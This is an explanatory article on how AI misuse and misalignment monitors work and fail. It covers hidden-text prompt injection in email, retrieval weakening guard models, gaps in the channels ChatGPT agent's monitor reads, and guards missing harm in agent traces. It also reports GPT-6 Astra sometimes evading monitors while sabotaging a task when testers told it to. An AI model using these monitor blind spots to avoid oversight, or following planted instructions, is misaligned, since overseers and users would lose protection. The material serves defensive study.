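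The hidden text often contains no instructions. In one of Sublime Security's examples, the attacker copied part of a real newsletter into a phishing email, apparently hoping a classifier would give weight to the harmless text. Sublime still flagged the message because of other signals, such as its links and sender. A Sublime researcher told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen cases of hidden filler in one week, but that "We did not see it work."

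An experiment with no attacker suggests that added text could sometimes change a guard model's verdict. Many AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection for relevant documents and adds them to the user's question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guard models on 6,795 harmful questions, with and without five Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. The passages didn't change what the user was asking for, so the verdict should have stayed the same.

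On average, 10.9% of the verdicts changed, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, changing 24% of its verdicts. About nine in ten of those changes were for the worse, so its recall on these questions fell by about 19 points. When the guards judged replies instead of questions, 8.4% of verdicts changed. The researchers checked 150 of those changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

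A guard that gives stable verdicts on questions may not do so on replies. GPT-oss-20B, a general-purpose open-weight model from OpenAI that the team used as a guard, was the second most stable of the five guards on questions. It was the least stable on replies, where it changed about 15% of its verdicts.

Dilution explains only part of this, because a single retrieved passage caused most of the changes. Adding more passages caused few further changes for most of the guards. Llama Guard 4 was the exception, and the share of its changes that were for the worse rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten.

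The passages seem to have made the guards more likely to answer "safe". On 1,569 harmless questions that sound dangerous, the passages changed about 14% of verdicts. Only a third of those changes were for the worse, and false positives fell overall. The reason may be that encyclopedia text resembles the harmless material in a guard's training data. Copied newsletter text could affect an email filter in the same way, although email filters also use evidence that the writer can't easily offset by adding text, such as the sender's history.

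She and colleagues tried two general remedies. Letting GPT-oss-120B reason for longer reduced the share of changed verdicts by about 0.5 percentage points on questions and 1.5 on replies. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved documents reduced changes in several cases, but for four of the five guards, harmful changes then made up a larger share of the changes on questions. A developer whose software keeps the question and the documents apart could instead give the guard only the question, as in the experiment's baseline. The documents would then need a separate check.

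### Safe documents and unsafe replies

Retrieved documents can also make the main model less cautious. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without five Wikipedia passages, and had Llama Guard 2 judge the replies. With passages, Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe replies rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Eight of the 11 models gave many more unsafe replies with retrieval.

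The team also labelled the retrieved passages, counting a set of five as harmful if two AI judges agreed that at least one passage was unsafe. The table gives the share of replies that were unsafe for five of the models:

| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | Harmful documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
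| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Harmful documents raised the rate most, but only 5.3% of the sets contained one. Harmless sets were so much more common that they led to most of Llama-3-8B's unsafe replies:

$$\frac{0.947 \times 7.9\%}{0.947 \times 7.9\% + 0.053 \times 31.5\%} \approx 82\%$$

A monitor that only screened retrieved documents, even perfectly, would therefore have prevented less than a fifth of them, so the replies need to be checked too.

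An and colleagues read a sample of these cases and found two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to harmful use, such as turning a passage about police tracking vehicles into advice on avoiding pursuit. At other times it added dangerous knowledge of its own, despite instructions to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training teaches models to refuse bare questions but doesn't carry over well to requests to summarise sources.

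Gemma's low rate of unsafe replies is misleading. On a separate set of harmless questions, it refused 22% and answered only 42.5% correctly, so it often seems to have been safe because it couldn't use the documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy on those questions and still gave few unsafe replies, so a model can use retrieved text well without becoming much less safe. All 11 models date from 2024 or earlier, so rates for current models may be very different.

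### Giving the monitor and the model the same text

Microsoft's main advice is to remove invisible characters before a filter looks for suspicious words. The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used* points out that the same cleaning protects an AI assistant that reads the inbox afterwards. That works only if the assistant gets the cleaned copy. If the filter cleans its own copy and leaves the original in the mailbox, the hidden instruction is missing from the text the filter checks but still reaches the assistant, which is worse than not cleaning.

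A monitor can also compare the text extracted from a file with the page as rendered. Microsoft's email filter can take a picture of a message and use text recognition to read the words a person would see. Hidden instructions are then in the file's text but not in the picture, and words split up in the file appear whole. The comparison needs more computing than reading the text alone, and recognition errors will create differences where nobody has hidden anything.

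Hidden text can also be legitimate. Scanned PDFs have text layers to make them searchable, and many newsletters contain preview text that the opened email doesn't display. Microsoft's first search for invisible characters kept matching emails with the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales, which use the same characters. After the researchers excluded those emojis, most matches were still harmless until the loan campaign began.

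It isn't clear how much either method adds to a good filter. Layers that didn't depend on the invisible characters flagged over 99% of the campaign's messages, using evidence such as the reputation of the sender and the links. That is reassuring about bulk phishing from disposable domains, but less so about an instruction planted in a file from a trusted colleague, which would have none of those warning signs.

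Marking text by source helps a model distinguish the user's instructions from those in untrusted content. Microsoft does this with a technique called spotlighting, so that the model can treat untrusted input as data. However, the model can still follow instructions in marked text. In its own answer sheet for Howard's quiz, Codex labelled the hidden notes as document content, but it still did the extra work that the document contained.

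Limits on what an agent may do don't depend on the model's judgement. Microsoft has developed FIDES, which PYMNTS describes as using information-flow control to block indirect injection deterministically. Information-flow control attaches a trust label to each piece of data and applies that label to anything derived from it. A rule could then allow an agent to draft a reply after reading a stranger's email but block it from sending money, even if the email has fooled the model.

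Such rules make agents less convenient to use. An agent that manages an inbox reads strangers' emails all day, so a strict rule would make it ask permission for almost everything, and a person who approves fifty requests a day will soon stop reading them. Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and changes to supplier details, which keeps the number of requests down. But an agent could still forward the $88,000 invoice without approval, since forwarding an email isn't a payment.

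Human approval has a further weakness when the instruction is hidden. A financial controller who sees "Forward this invoice to accounts payable?" next to an ordinary-looking email has no reason to refuse. The approval request would be more useful if it also showed the text that prompted the action, including any text the mail program hides. Trent recommends confirming changes to bank details by phone, which works whichever version of the email the agent, the monitor or the controller has read.

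## ChatGPT agent: extending a monitor to tool calls

A user with harmful aims can do more with an agent than with a chatbot. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, could operate a web browser, run code in a terminal, make spreadsheets and slides, and open files from services such as Google Drive. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. As a precaution, it launched the agent with a monitor for biological misuse that checks tool calls as well as the user's messages and the model's answers.

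### A topic check, then a judgement

ChatGPT agent's monitor is an earlier version of GPT-6 Astra's two-tier monitor. Its fast classifier decides only whether content is about biology, and its reasoning model then compares the agent's response with a list of biological threats.

The list has three main categories. *Weaponization* is help with almost no legitimate use, such as getting around the screening of DNA orders. *High-risk dual use* is help that would make a real difference to someone designing, modifying or spreading a self-replicating biological agent, but that a vaccine researcher might also need. *Low-risk dual use* is general explanation that wouldn't directly enable anyone to run an experiment. Many of the hardest decisions are about how much detail moves an answer from low risk to high risk.

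### What "external tool calls" leaves unclear

OpenAI writes that the system "scans user messages, external tool calls, and the final model output" and that its protections cover 100% of the agent's production traffic. So every conversation goes through the system, but the monitor may read only part of each one.

Strictly, a tool call doesn't include the result that comes back, but people also use the term loosely for the whole exchange. The card's wording therefore settles some channels and not others:

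| Content | Does the monitor read it? |
|---|---|
| The user's messages | Yes |
| Requests the agent sends to tools | Yes |
| Text that tools return | Only if "tool calls" includes results |
| Screenshots from the visual browser | Unclear, as the description doesn't mention images |
| Files the agent downloads or opens | Unclear |
| The agent's reasoning and unfinished work | Not listed, though outside testers suggest that some monitoring covers it |
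| Spreadsheets and slides the agent makes | Only if they count as "final output" |
| The final answer | Yes |

The outside testers, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, spent 40 hours attacking the system and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some but not all layers of defence. The card reports that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring during reasoning and tool use, which could be a single point of failure. This implies that a monitor reads the agent's intermediate work, but OpenAI also acknowledges that users might briefly see forbidden information in a summary of the agent's reasoning, or in its visible steps, before the monitor blocks the final answer. OpenAI considers the risk limited because the information is unlikely to be detailed enough to act on.

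A misuse monitor that skips tool results may miss less than it might seem. A user could open most of the same web pages without the agent, so the danger comes mainly from what the model adds by selecting, combining and troubleshooting, and much of that ends up in its answer. But the monitor may be unable to judge the answer without the tool results. If an agent opens a page that describes four methods and replies that the third would suit the user best, the monitor needs the page to identify the recommended method.

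OpenAI has separate filters for prompt injection, which presumably check tool results because that is where injections arrive. A filter that looks for instructions aimed at the agent would let through a dangerous document without them. OpenAI also restricted what the agent's tools could retrieve. It blocked certain websites associated with illegal or harmful activity, and at launch it limited the terminal's network access to downloading images and certain datasets.

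### How misses add up across two tiers

OpenAI tested the tiers separately:

| Tier | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Content representative of ordinary traffic | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Deliberately difficult biology cases | 0.838 | 0.647 |

Harmful content has to be flagged by both tiers before the system blocks it, so misses accumulate. Multiplying the two recalls gives

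$$0.960 \times 0.838 \approx 0.80$$

At these rates, the two monitors together would miss about 20 of every 100 harmful items. The classifier would miss 4, and the reasoning monitor would clear about 16 of the 96 it received.

This is only an illustration, because neither figure is quite the one the calculation needs. If *H* means that an item is harmful, *T* that the topic classifier flags it and *R* that the reasoning monitor flags it, the pair's recall is

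$$P(T \mid H) \times P(R \mid H, T)$$

The classifier flags a 0.960 share of *all* biology content, most of which is harmless. Dangerous requests might be easier to recognise as biology, or harder if the user has disguised them. The 0.838 comes from a test that OpenAI deliberately made difficult. It included borderline cases and successful attacks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, all labelled by biology experts. The reasoning monitor would probably catch a larger share of plain requests.

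OpenAI has since measured the two tiers together. For GPT-5.6, released in 2026, OpenAI reports the whole system's recall on a set of difficult cases:

| Subject | Prompts | Replies | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall recall figures are higher than those for prompts or replies alone, so they can't be averages. They presumably count a case as caught if the monitor flags either the prompt or the reply. If the two checks failed independently, overall recall would be about 98.7% for biology and 94.9% for cybersecurity. The system missed about four times as many cases as those figures imply in both subjects, so the checks tend to fail on the same conversations. In cybersecurity, checking prompts as well as replies adds less than one percentage point to recall, whereas the prompt and image checks in ChatGPT Images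 2.0 had mostly separate weaknesses.

The higher biology figure doesn't prove that the monitor has improved since 2025, because the test cases and the first tier both changed. OpenAI also gives no separate recall figure for tool calls, the channel it added to the monitor for ChatGPT agent.

The same monitor's recall can change when it checks different traffic. In August 2025, OpenAI put the same two tiers around GPT-5 and did not test them again, reasoning that it had already tested them. But GPT-5 was the first model with this level of biological safeguards that OpenAI offered through its API, where customers connect their own tools. The earlier results may not hold for traffic from those tools.

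### False alarms in a task with hundreds of calls

The topic classifier's false alarms add little work for the slower model. At a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737, the classifier passes on about 130 items for every 100 in the traffic that are about biology. If biology made up 2% of traffic (an invented share), the slower model would have to read only 2.6% of all traffic.

A false alarm from the reasoning monitor can block legitimate work. For every 100 forbidden items in its test, the monitor flagged 84 and also flagged about 46 items that OpenAI's policy allows. The card doesn't give the number of allowed items, so readers can't work out the false-positive rate. Ordinary biology traffic should contain far fewer borderline cases than the test, but it also contains far fewer forbidden ones, so precision in use could be higher or lower than the test's 0.647.

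A false alarm in a chat blocks one answer, but a false alarm on any tool call can interrupt an agent's whole task. For example, a microbiologist might ask an agent to collect papers, extract the growth conditions from each and put them in a spreadsheet. The task might take 300 tool calls, nearly all of them about biology, so the first tier would send almost everything to the second. If the second tier wrongly flagged one call in 1,000, the repeated-checks formula for long documents gives a 26% chance of at least one interruption. An interruption can also do damage by leaving a task half done, for example if the agent has emailed only half the people on a list.

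OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before GPT-6 Astra's release, warns customers that safety checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had knowingly accepted lower precision in return for higher recall. It planned to offer vetted researchers a less restricted version that would give detailed answers on dual-use biology but still block help with weapons. This should reduce false alarms for those researchers, who would otherwise get the most.

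### Refusals, bans and repairs

The monitor only has to catch what the model fails to refuse. When OpenAI tested the agent without the monitor, 96.9% of its responses were safe on risky prompts resembling production traffic, and 87.9% were safe on difficult prompts from testers with biosafety-related doctorates. The monitor would therefore have to catch about one in eight responses to the difficult prompts.

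Newer models still carry out some harmful tasks when they control a computer. Anthropic (2026) gave its models 112 such tasks, covering surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse, without the extra safeguards it adds to its products. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 79.5% of them and Claude Mythos 5.1 refused 87.5%, so an operator who relied on refusals alone would let through about an eighth to a fifth of these requests.

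Account-level enforcement is for users who get past both the model and the monitor. OpenAI expects that causing severe biological harm would take weeks or months of persistent questioning, which gives the company time to notice a pattern. Automated systems and human reviewers, including biothreat experts, examine conversations for violations and ban people who seek help with a biological weapon. OpenAI also tries to detect people who return under new accounts, and in extreme cases it may notify the police.

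OpenAI tested this process on two days of traffic from its testers. The process flagged every tester who was active in that period for human review, and staff banned their accounts. This shows that the process works from start to finish, but the testers were attacking the system intensively. A user who asked one careful question a week would be much harder to find. The test also didn't measure how many innocent researchers would be flagged.

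For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes steps between extra monitoring and a ban, such as blocking a wider range of answers or inviting the user to apply for vetted access. It calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" because the same knowledge can help both attackers and defenders.

OpenAI also repairs gaps after launch. It learns of attacks from social media, from a bounty programme that pays selected researchers for reusable attacks, and from its own detection in live traffic. A response team reproduces the attack, confirms that the monitor missed it and patches the system. The team may also recommend retraining the model. Before launch, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found seven attacks that worked across many requests on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched them all.

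These repairs have to continue as testers find new attacks. OpenAI reports that AISI found general-purpose attacks on GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing so far, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar attacks. OpenAI also has to notice a failure before it can repair it. The monitor raises no alerts about a channel it doesn't read, so OpenAI would have to learn of misuse there from an outside report or from signs elsewhere in the conversation.

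### Full coverage, for a different monitor

OpenAI went much further in September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the company has added misalignment monitoring to "all tool-using inference" in the model's external deployment, which takes significant computing power. The monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions and the conversation's inputs and outputs in ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the Responses interface. It does not cover the Chat Completions interface, so "all" is slightly too strong if customers use tools there with reasoning switched off.

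A misalignment monitor checks the model's conduct, while a misuse monitor checks for harmful aims in the user. If a user asks an agent to tidy a shared folder and it deletes a colleague's files, the misalignment monitor should flag the agent for exceeding its instructions, although the user did nothing wrong. If a user asks for help with a dangerous virus and the agent does exactly as asked, there may be no such misalignment to flag. Only the misuse monitor is designed to catch that request, so full coverage by one monitor is not evidence of full coverage by the other.

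The misuse monitor can block a reply before the user receives it. The misalignment monitor runs alongside the agent and can pause or end a conversation, but OpenAI acknowledges that the agent may take harmful actions before the monitor steps in. In ChatGPT and Codex, users may be able to review a paused action and let the agent continue, while a task running through the API just stops.

OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told GPT-6 Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors while sabotaging a task, it sometimes succeeded. A monitor that relies on reasoning will therefore also need good evidence from the model's actions.

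OpenAI's description of the misuse monitor has become less specific. The GPT-6 Astra card says that the two tiers scan "messages in the conversation" and no longer mentions external tool calls. Those messages may include both calls and results, so the new wording could describe the same coverage as in 2025 or wider coverage. For accounts it considers high-risk, OpenAI has expanded the context available to its monitors, which should help them detect harm that emerges over several steps. It has also added classifiers that read the model's internal states. The misalignment monitor shows that a developer can read calls, actions and reasoning at the scale of a commercial product if it is willing to pay for the computing.

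### What Anthropic and Google disclose

Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that its classifiers must process trillions of input and output tokens. Tool results are part of a model's input, so these tokens could include web pages and program output, but Anthropic didn't specify in that description which kinds of input the classifiers check.

Anthropic uses the same kind of summaries to review the work of agents that operate a computer as it does to find influence operations. Before launching its computer-use tool, it found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. It responded with new detection methods and an option to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse. Disabling one tool is a useful step between a warning and a ban, since the user can still chat.

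Google Cloud documents what Model Armor screens, but Model Armor is a product that customers add to their own applications. We can't tell from its documentation which channels Google monitors when people use Google's own agents.

### What a developer can't see

When a business builds an agent on an AI developer's API, the business often runs the tools itself. The model writes a call, the business's software carries it out, and the business decides what to send back. The developer can read the call and the returned text but can't check what the tool did. For example, "Submit order 4471" could be an order for printer paper or laboratory supplies, and only the business's records show which.

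OpenAI may not know which person is making a request, because one business account can serve thousands of people. Banning the account would punish all of them for one person's requests. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced a safety identifier, a field in which a business can give each of its users a distinct label. OpenAI can then withhold output from one suspicious user until the monitor has checked it, or refuse that user's future requests, though this relies on the business assigning the labels correctly. If a business keeps sending harmful biological requests without using the field, OpenAI may revoke its access.

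Under a zero data retention agreement, a developer doesn't keep a customer's prompts and replies after processing them, which limits what it can learn over time. OpenAI can still screen each reply as the model produces it, and by law it keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for review. But OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing checks for these customers evaluate each interaction individually. A user who splits a harmful project into ordinary-looking requests would leave no history for those checks to examine.

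Anthropic first dealt with this by requiring retention. From 9 June 2026, organisations with zero-retention arrangements, including those that reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, had to accept 30 days of storage to use its most capable models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that serious misuse can extend across many sessions and accounts, so analysing each interaction and then discarding it isn't enough. Many regulated businesses found the storage hard to accept.

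Both companies then designed systems that compare interactions without showing the contents to the developer's staff. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing its version, Private Safety Processing, with early customers. The customer stores the content or controls the encryption keys, automated systems look for patterns, and OpenAI receives only the type and severity of any alert. OpenAI can decide on enforcement from that information, and the customer can share more to appeal.

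Anthropic's version also lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send alerts to the customer, whose staff review them. This suits a bank where a criminal has stolen an employee's password, because the bank wants to find the intruder and has staff trained to do it. It would work less well at a small firm where the person misusing the model also reads the alerts. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026 and let eligible customers use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention in the meantime. This leaves a temporary gap in the monitoring that the 30-day rule was meant to allow.

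None of these arrangements covers an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computer, because the developer receives no prompts, tool calls or account records. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put open models four to eight months behind closed ones, a gap that had narrowed over the previous two years. A capability that a developer can monitor today may therefore be available without a monitor in less than a year.

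## Why a harm caught in a prompt is missed in an agent's trace

A developer can send every tool call and result to a monitor, as OpenAI has done to watch for misaligned behaviour, but still not have a guard model that can judge the trace. Qwen3Guard-0.6B, a small open-weight guard, has an F1 of about 75 to 86 on seven of eight tests of prompts and replies, but it scores 9.83 on ATBench, a test made up of agents' traces.

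Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) report both results in *UNIGUARD*. They argue that the same safety problem can reach a guard in many forms, and that a guard trained on one form often fails on the others. To fix this, they built UniGuard by retraining Qwen3Guard-0.6B on cases they had written out in several forms.

### One harm in five forms

In this invented case, a company's confidential customer list ends up in the wrong hands:

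| Form | What the guard reads |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A user asks for help taking the customer list to a rival firm |
| Reply | An assistant explains how to export the list and send it |
| Conversation | A user starts with a question about backups and gradually gets the assistant to help send the list out |
| Agent trace | A user asks for a backup of the sales folder, and the agent puts the customer list on a public link |
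| Multi-agent trace | One agent finds that the list is confidential, and another sends it out anyway |

The prompt states the harmful aim, so a guard can recognise it from the wording. In the agent trace, the user's request is innocent and the harm lies in one tool call. The harm also comes from a careless agent rather than a hostile user, and a misuse monitor may not check for agent carelessness at all.

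The forms in UniGuard's training data can differ more than this. In the paper's worked example, all of them involve presentations, but the harms have little in common. The original item is a harmless reply with tips for giving a presentation at work. In the agent trace made from it, a user asks for help deleting old presentation files and the agent deletes all the files, including a recent draft. In the multi-agent trace, a reviewing agent ignores a warning that meeting minutes are confidential. In the conversation, an assistant advises a founder to hide evidence of bias in a hiring tool from investors.

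### A thousand synthetic traces

For *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 1,000 traces, because real records of agents causing harm are rare and often sensitive. For each trace, their software chose where the risk came from, how the agent would fail and what harm would follow, and picked tools from a pool of 2,084. A planner laid out the task, and other components wrote the request, the tool calls, the results and the replies.

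The team made safe and unsafe versions of the same scenarios. In a safe version, the risk may still be present, but the agent refuses or checks before acting. Some traces also separate the cause from the damage, so a permission granted early becomes dangerous only several turns later. The average trace has nine turns and about 3,950 tokens.

Five reviewers then checked every trace. They changed only five of the safe or unsafe labels, which left 503 safe traces and 497 unsafe ones.

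In one unsafe trace, an agent checks whether a vehicle's alarm is on. The tool is supposed to only read the vehicle's state, but its result shows that it also changed the sensitivity of the collision-avoidance system. The agent overlooks this and replies that the vehicle appears secure. Nothing in the request or the reply would trigger a content filter.

Li and colleagues report precision and recall as well as F1. The last column below follows from their figures:

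| Guard or model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Safe traces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 40.0% | 0.4% | 0.8 | Under 1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 85.7% | 3.8% | 7.3 | Under 1% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 63.8% | 30.9% | 41.7 | 17% |
| AgentDoG 4B | 59.2% | 88.9% | 71.1 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.6% | 79.3% | 71.8 | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.5% | 87.1% | 76.7 | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.3% | 71.0% | 74.9 | 18% |
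| *Flagging every trace* | 49.7% | 100% | 66.4 | 100% |

Llama Guard 3's F1 of 7.3 means it caught about 19 of the 497 unsafe traces. Its precision was high, so it rarely raised a false alarm. AgentDoG, a guard trained on agents' traces, caught nearly nine in ten unsafe traces but also flagged three in five safe ones.

Models are also better at flagging a trace than at identifying what went wrong. GPT-5.4 identified the correct source of risk in 33.6% of the unsafe traces and AgentDoG in 46.8%, while human annotators agreed with the benchmark's label 84.7% of the time on a sample of 50. An alert may therefore lead a reviewer to look in the wrong place first.

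### Is the trace the problem, or the harm?

The fall from about 80 to about 10 has several possible causes, and the format of the trace is only one of them.

The guards' instructions may explain some of the misses. Li and colleagues used each guard's official instructions, and those for Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard ask only about the last message. In the vehicle trace, the last message is a harmless sentence about an alarm, so "safe" is a defensible answer to that question. Qwen3Guard's instructions also list the kinds of content to look for, such as violence, sexual material and personal information. Deleting the wrong files doesn't clearly fit any of them.

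Length is only part of the explanation. Dilution can hide a harmful passage in a long document, but guards also fail on short traces. Traces in R-Judge, an older test built from agents' interaction records, average only about 470 tokens, yet *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores of 10.5 for Llama Guard 3 and 15.7 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on that test.

Training a guard to read traces is not enough either. PolicyGuard-4B, which was trained to check whether an agent's trace breaks a stated rule, scored 87.59 on a test of that task but 7.05 on ATBench.

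The best evidence on this question comes from Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, who tested guards on about 7,200 individual tool calls from agents' records. They grouped the calls by source. In one set, the user had asked for something harmful. The other two mostly involve instructions planted by a third party, and one of them also contains tools that are harmful in themselves. The table gives recall, counting borderline calls as unsafe:

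| Tool calls from | Llama Guard 3 8B | Qwen3Guard 8B | TS-Guard 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful user requests (AgentHarm) | 81.3% | 85.0% | 97.0% |
| Planted instructions and harmful tools (ASB) | 15.5% | 7.6% | 93.9% |
| Planted instructions in harmless tasks (AgentDojo) | 21.9% | 1.7% | 89.5% |

TS-Guard is the team's own guard for tool calls, and its training data included other parts of ASB. The two ordinary guards did well on tool calls when the user had asked for the harm, but they missed most of the calls whose danger came from somewhere else. So the main difficulty for these guards is harm that lies in an action rather than in the user's words, not the agent's record itself.

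Pham and colleagues measured whether a guard represents the five forms of a case similarly. In the original Qwen3Guard's internal representation, the item most similar to a given form belonged to the same case only 3.0% of the time, compared with 43.1% for UniGuard. But if the forms of one case describe different harms, as in the presentation example, there is no strong reason to expect a guard to represent them alike. The study could have separated form from content by giving the original Qwen3Guard the same cases in all five forms and reporting its F1 on each form.

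### Training on all the forms at once

UniGuard's training data started with 1,000 cases from four public safety datasets. An uncensored language model wrote the conversations and traces, because an ordinary one might have refused. This produced about 8,500 examples, 71% of them traces from single or multiple agents. The same case can have both safe and unsafe traces.

The training minimises the sum of three penalties, or losses:

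$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{contrastive}} + L_{\text{calibration}}$$

The classification loss is the usual penalty for a wrong label. The contrastive loss pulls together the forms of one case that have the same label. The guard turns each example *i* into a list of numbers, *z*, scaled so that the dot product of two lists measures their similarity. If *P(i)* is the set of other forms with the same case and label, the loss for example *i* is

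$$-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p / 0.07)}{\sum_{a} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a / 0.07)}$$

where *a* runs over all the other examples in the batch. The team trained in batches of 32, with two forms from each of 16 cases. Suppose both forms of one case are unsafe. If the first is no more similar to its partner than to the other 30 examples, the loss is about 3.4. If its similarity is 0.8 to its partner and 0.5 to everything else, the loss falls to about 0.35. This also pushes apart unsafe examples from different cases, so it is up to the classification loss to keep safe and unsafe separate.

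The calibration loss concerns the guard's confidence. A guard gives a probability along with its verdict, and an operator may want to act on confident verdicts and send the rest to a person. That works only if the probability means something. Let *c* be the guard's confidence in its verdict on one form, and *r* the average probability it gives the correct label on the other forms of the case. The loss is

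$$0.2 \times \max(0,\, c - r - 0.05)^2 + 0.1 \times \max(0,\, r - c - 0.05)^2$$

A guard that is 95% confident about an agent trace, but assigns the correct label a probability of only 60% on the matching conversation, has a loss of 0.018. If the two numbers are swapped, the loss is 0.009. The penalty for overconfidence is twice as large because nobody reviews a confident mistake, while an underconfident verdict only adds to the reviewers' work.

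### What each loss contributed

To measure calibration, Pham and colleagues sorted verdicts into groups by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct verdicts. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the group:

$$\text{ECE} = 100 \times \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\, \left| \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \right|$$

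Here *n* is the number of verdicts in group *b* and *N* is the total. On ATBench, the original Qwen3Guard-0.6B had a calibration error of 49 points. It was probably right about half the time, as any guard that passes nearly everything would be, so its confidence must have been close to 100% on nearly every verdict. An operator who sent only low-confidence verdicts to a reviewer would have sent hardly any.

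| Training | F1 on ATBench | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 9.83 | 49.2 |
| Classification loss only | 46.67 | 38.6 |
| Classification and calibration | 42.58 | 10.6 |
| Classification and contrastive | 65.99 | 26.4 |
| All three (UniGuard) | 66.40 | 7.9 |

Ordinary training on the new data produced about two thirds of the improvement in F1. The contrastive loss produced most of the rest, and the calibration loss made the guard's probabilities more reliable without changing F1 much. The retrained guard still classified prompts and replies almost as well as before, with F1 falling by an average of only 0.35 points.

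Larger versions of UniGuard did hardly any better, with the 8-billion-parameter version scoring 66.82 compared with the 0.6-billion one. Removing the agent traces from the training data lowered F1 to 62.35, and removing the multi-agent traces lowered it to 63.13, but no experiment removed both. The results therefore don't show whether a guard can learn to judge traces from prompts, replies and conversations alone, which would be the most useful kind of transfer between forms. Although ATBench's format was new to UniGuard, its kinds of failure were already in the training data, because UniGuard's synthetic traces use 14 types of failure that match ATBench's list one for one.

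### A score that flagging everything would match

In Pham and colleagues' comparison, UniGuard has an F1 of 66.40 on ATBench, about what it would get by flagging every trace. UniGuard is small enough to run on a phone, and GPT-5.2 scored only slightly higher, at 66.52. AgentDoG scored 71.10 and Llama Guard 3 scored 7.30.

Pham and colleagues don't give precision or recall, so the F1 alone doesn't establish that UniGuard can tell safe traces from unsafe ones. The same is true of GPT-5.2's score in that comparison, but in Li and colleagues' run, GPT-5.2 labelled 69% of the traces correctly, compared with about 50% for flagging every trace.

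Some indirect evidence favours UniGuard. The team tested a policy in which the guard decides only when its confidence is above a threshold and leaves the rest to a person or a stronger model. They set the threshold on UniGuard's own development data, aiming to decide at least 80% of cases there. On ATBench, the guard decided 73% of cases, and its F1 on those rose to 74.95. If its confidence carried no information, F1 should have stayed about the same.

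The version without the calibration loss reached a higher F1, 87.54, but decided only 34% of the traces, which would leave about 660 of every 1,000 for review instead of 270. Calibration helps here mainly because a threshold chosen on familiar data still works roughly the same way on unfamiliar traces. An operator who cared only about accuracy might prefer the uncalibrated version and accept the extra reviews.

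Pham and colleagues do not claim that UniGuard can handle new subjects, tools or policies, or new ways for groups of agents to fail. They also warn that synthetic traces may be simpler than real ones. Adding training data with written policies raised UniGuard's F1 on PolicyGuardBench, the test of stated rules, from 64.78 to 70.26 but barely changed its score on ATBench, so learning to apply stated rules did little to improve the kind of judgement ATBench tests.

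### Harm divided into innocent steps

Some harmful tasks look harmless at every step. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 2,653 such tasks for agents that operate computers. Each pairs a harmful objective with steps that would be normal in software work. The researchers ran candidate tasks in isolated environments, used AI judges to confirm that the steps served the objective, and had people remove duplicates and unrealistic cases.

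The researchers then gave four guard models the text of the steps, starting with the first and adding the others in order. The text didn't include what an agent did in response.

| Guard model | First step | First three steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.11% | 22.04% | 27.03% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 2.30% | 11.46% | 16.59% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 1.36% | 9.52% | 15.30% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.87% | 10.32% | 16.21% |

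The low figures for the first step don't necessarily mean the guards made mistakes. If a step is ordinary by itself, a guard that flagged it would also flag thousands of developers doing their jobs. The last column is more worrying. Separate checks on the rooftop photograph and its sentence each see only one part, but these guards had the whole sequence and still missed at least 73% of the tasks.

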